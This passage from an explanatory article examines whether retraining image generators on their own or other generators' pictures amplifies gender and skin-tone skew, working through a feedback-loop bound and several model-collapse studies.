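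The multiplier matters as much as s. A model that exactly reproduces the proportions in its data has a multiplier of 1, so the share of men stays at 75% whatever s is. If a service edits prompts to halve the odds that a picture shows a man, 60% of its pictures show men, and adding them to the training data reduces the skew.

The relevant share of generated pictures, s, is also the share for a particular subject. A collection with 10% generated pictures overall might have far more among its portraits of CEOs and almost none among its holiday snapshots. Outsiders can't check this for current commercial generators, whose training data are secret.

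### A limit on the total

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a more general limit. Suppose a model's output is never more than δ points more skewed than its training data, and the process settles with the output D points more skewed than the real data. Generated pictures then carry an excess of s·D into the next training set, and the next model adds at most δ to that. So D ≤ s·D + δ, which gives

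D ≤ δ / (1 − s)

The total is at most 2δ at s = 50% and 5δ at s = 80%. At s = 100%, it has no upper limit.

Their image experiments used models that label photographs, and added some of those labels to the next training set. One test used imSitu, the photo collection behind the cooking example. For activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model labeled people female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rose to 95% when models supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied 80%. Most of the increase therefore happened before any model's labels entered the training data. The male skew also grew for activities that mostly showed men.

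In the other test, half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.3 percentage points when models supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when they supplied 80%. The same kind of loop was nearly harmless here because the first model barely distorted its data.

### Generators trained only on their own pictures

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) ran the closest test of the claim on a text-to-image generator. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate pictures from a fixed set of captions, trained it further on those pictures, and repeated the process for ten generations. They then generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and used a classifier to label gender.

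The pictures generally shifted toward women, even for occupations that already showed mostly women. Amplifying existing majorities would instead have made mostly male occupations more male. Colours also became more saturated with each round. When the researchers reduced the saturation of the generated pictures after every round, the gender shares for most occupations moved back toward their original values.

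Hu and colleagues conclude that saturation drove the change, perhaps because the model associates vivid colours with women. But the classifier might be more likely to label a vividly coloured person as female, which would mean that the people drawn changed less than their labels did. With only 100 pictures per occupation, the result for any one occupation is uncertain by several points. Even so, the experiment shows that a flaw unrelated to gender can build up over the rounds and shift the gender shares.

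An earlier study, *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), found that repeated training on generated images can eliminate a group from the output. The researchers trained chains of variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of generator, with each model learning only from the previous one's images. When the chains started from the CelebA photographs, where about 42% of the people are men, the share of men fell to 0% within ten generations.

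This result looks like the runaway column of the table, but others from the same study don't fit a rule that majorities grow. The CelebA chain also converged on faces that a classifier labelled "unattractive", although 51% of the original faces were labelled "attractive". With the FairFace photographs, the pictures deteriorated badly, but the groups stayed balanced according to the main text. An appendix reports that the share of women rose, though they were a slight minority in the data. Coloured handwritten digits ended up looking like an 8, or like all the digits overlaid, and changing the initial balance of the groups made little difference.

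The face generators broke down quickly, and Wyllie and colleagues judged that the images stopped being useful for training a classifier somewhere between the first and fifth generation. By that point, the gender labels may depend more on how the classifier handles blurry images than on the gender of the faces generated. The 0% result is good evidence that the chain of generators lost the variety in its data, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a large diffusion model that still trains on real photographs would behave.

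Including real pictures in the training data greatly slowed the decline in tests with coloured digits. The researchers also tried to correct the loop by choosing pictures for each training batch so that the groups were as equal as possible. This kept the generators more balanced than doing nothing, but on CelebA the collapse was too strong for it to keep the groups equal.

The Montreal summary reports that, in related experiments, adding new real pictures in every round could prevent the decline in image quality and variety, while reusing the same ones could not. However, the arithmetic above gives the same group shares for new and reused pictures, provided both contain the same mix of people.

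### One round with partly generated data

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a range of values of s. They replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a collection of 2.77 million captioned web pictures with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions, then trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. In a second experiment, they did the same with the COCO photographs and trained two captioning models.

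Bias did not increase uniformly as the share of generated images grew. CLIP's gap in finding pictures of different age groups widened, its gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed the same, and one of its gender gaps narrowed. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

The captioning models were just as inconsistent. The researchers masked words such as "woman" in the captions and measured how much more easily a program could guess the person's group from a model's captions than from human ones. In one model, the score for skin tone rose from 1.1 with no generated pictures to 3.1 with only generated pictures. In the other, it was 2.2 in both cases. The second model's gender score rose from 3.6 with no generated pictures to 7.6 when 20% were generated, then fell to 2.2 when all were.

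Chen and colleagues suggest that replacing original images with biased generated ones may have changed little because the original collections were already very skewed. COCO's validation pictures, for example, include 7,466 labelled as men and 3,314 as women. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which they suggest may have kept the new models from learning about gender or age at all. Better generators that produce clear faces would not have this effect.

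A third reason is how they made the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified gender imbalance by only 0.68 points when they used its own training captions as prompts. Detailed captions from another collection probably leave it little more room to add skew than its training captions do, so the multiplier in this experiment may have been close to 1. The experiment also covers only one round and tests models that interpret pictures, so it can't show how a generator changes over several rounds.

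Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a longer loop of up to ten generations. They kept the real data, discarded the oldest generated images and filtered out poor ones. The direction of the change again depended on the dataset and the models, but they measured how accurately classifiers recognised subgroups of digits and objects, not how often a generator produced each group.

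### Short prompts and selected pictures

Pictures on the web often come from much shorter prompts than these experiments used. Take the earlier example of 1,000 real pictures of engineers, from which a faithful model learns to draw 10% women for the prompt "engineer". Suppose people post 1,000 of its pictures with that prompt as the caption:

| | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures of engineers | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 350 of 2,000 (17.5%) |
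| Captions that don't indicate gender | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |

Feedback makes the collection more skewed, but the next faithful model will still draw 10% women for "engineer". A researcher can therefore detect the change by counting the pictures in the collection, but not by testing the short prompt.

The multiplier also depends on which pictures people post and which ones developers keep. If a model doubles the odds that a picture shows a man, but its users are twice as likely to post a picture of a woman, the two effects cancel. A filter that favours pictures of women, as the LAION-Aesthetics predictor seems to, would also raise the share of women, while a filter that removes them would lower it.

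Choosing which pictures to train on can slow the loss of variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained repeatedly on generated pictures increasingly copy their training data, and that choosing a more varied set of pictures for each round largely prevents this. However, the paper measured quality and diversity, and a varied set of pictures can still contain very few women.

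### Small groups and stable counts

Chance can remove a small group even if no model adds any skew. In a training set of 128 pictures, a group with a 5% share has about six pictures on average, but three or nine would not be unusual. If the next model trains only on generated pictures, it learns that accidental share, and a group that reaches zero can't return. With a million pictures, the group's share would typically vary by only about 0.02 percentage points per round. Losses in small experiments may therefore be weak evidence about web-scale training, except for groups so rare that even a huge collection has only a handful of pictures of them.

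A group can also keep its share of the output while its pictures change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained generators for six rounds on small mixtures of real and generated examples. In a test with pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after the sixth round, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level.

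The researchers randomly altered some generated examples before reusing them. Such changes can push common items just across the boundary into the rare category while scattering that category's typical members, so the category's total doesn't reflect that loss. Similarly, a generator might keep drawing 25% of engineers as women while more of those women become borderline cases for the gender classifier, and an audit that only counts labels would miss the change.

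### Successive generators in practice

Evidence from released models is mixed. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) discusses a decline in the diversity of skin tones in Stable Diffusion's images. It suggests limiting synthetic training data as one remedy if such data contributed to the decline, but it didn't test whether they did.

For gender, Gupta and Brown found that the shortfall of women widened up to SDXL and then shrank in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and OpenAI found more varied people in GPT-4o's pictures than in DALL-E 3's. These results contradict the claim that every new generation is worse, but generated pictures may still have added some skew that other changes outweighed. Isolating that effect would require training the same generator several times on collections that differ only in their share of generated pictures, then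 testing each version with the short prompts people type.
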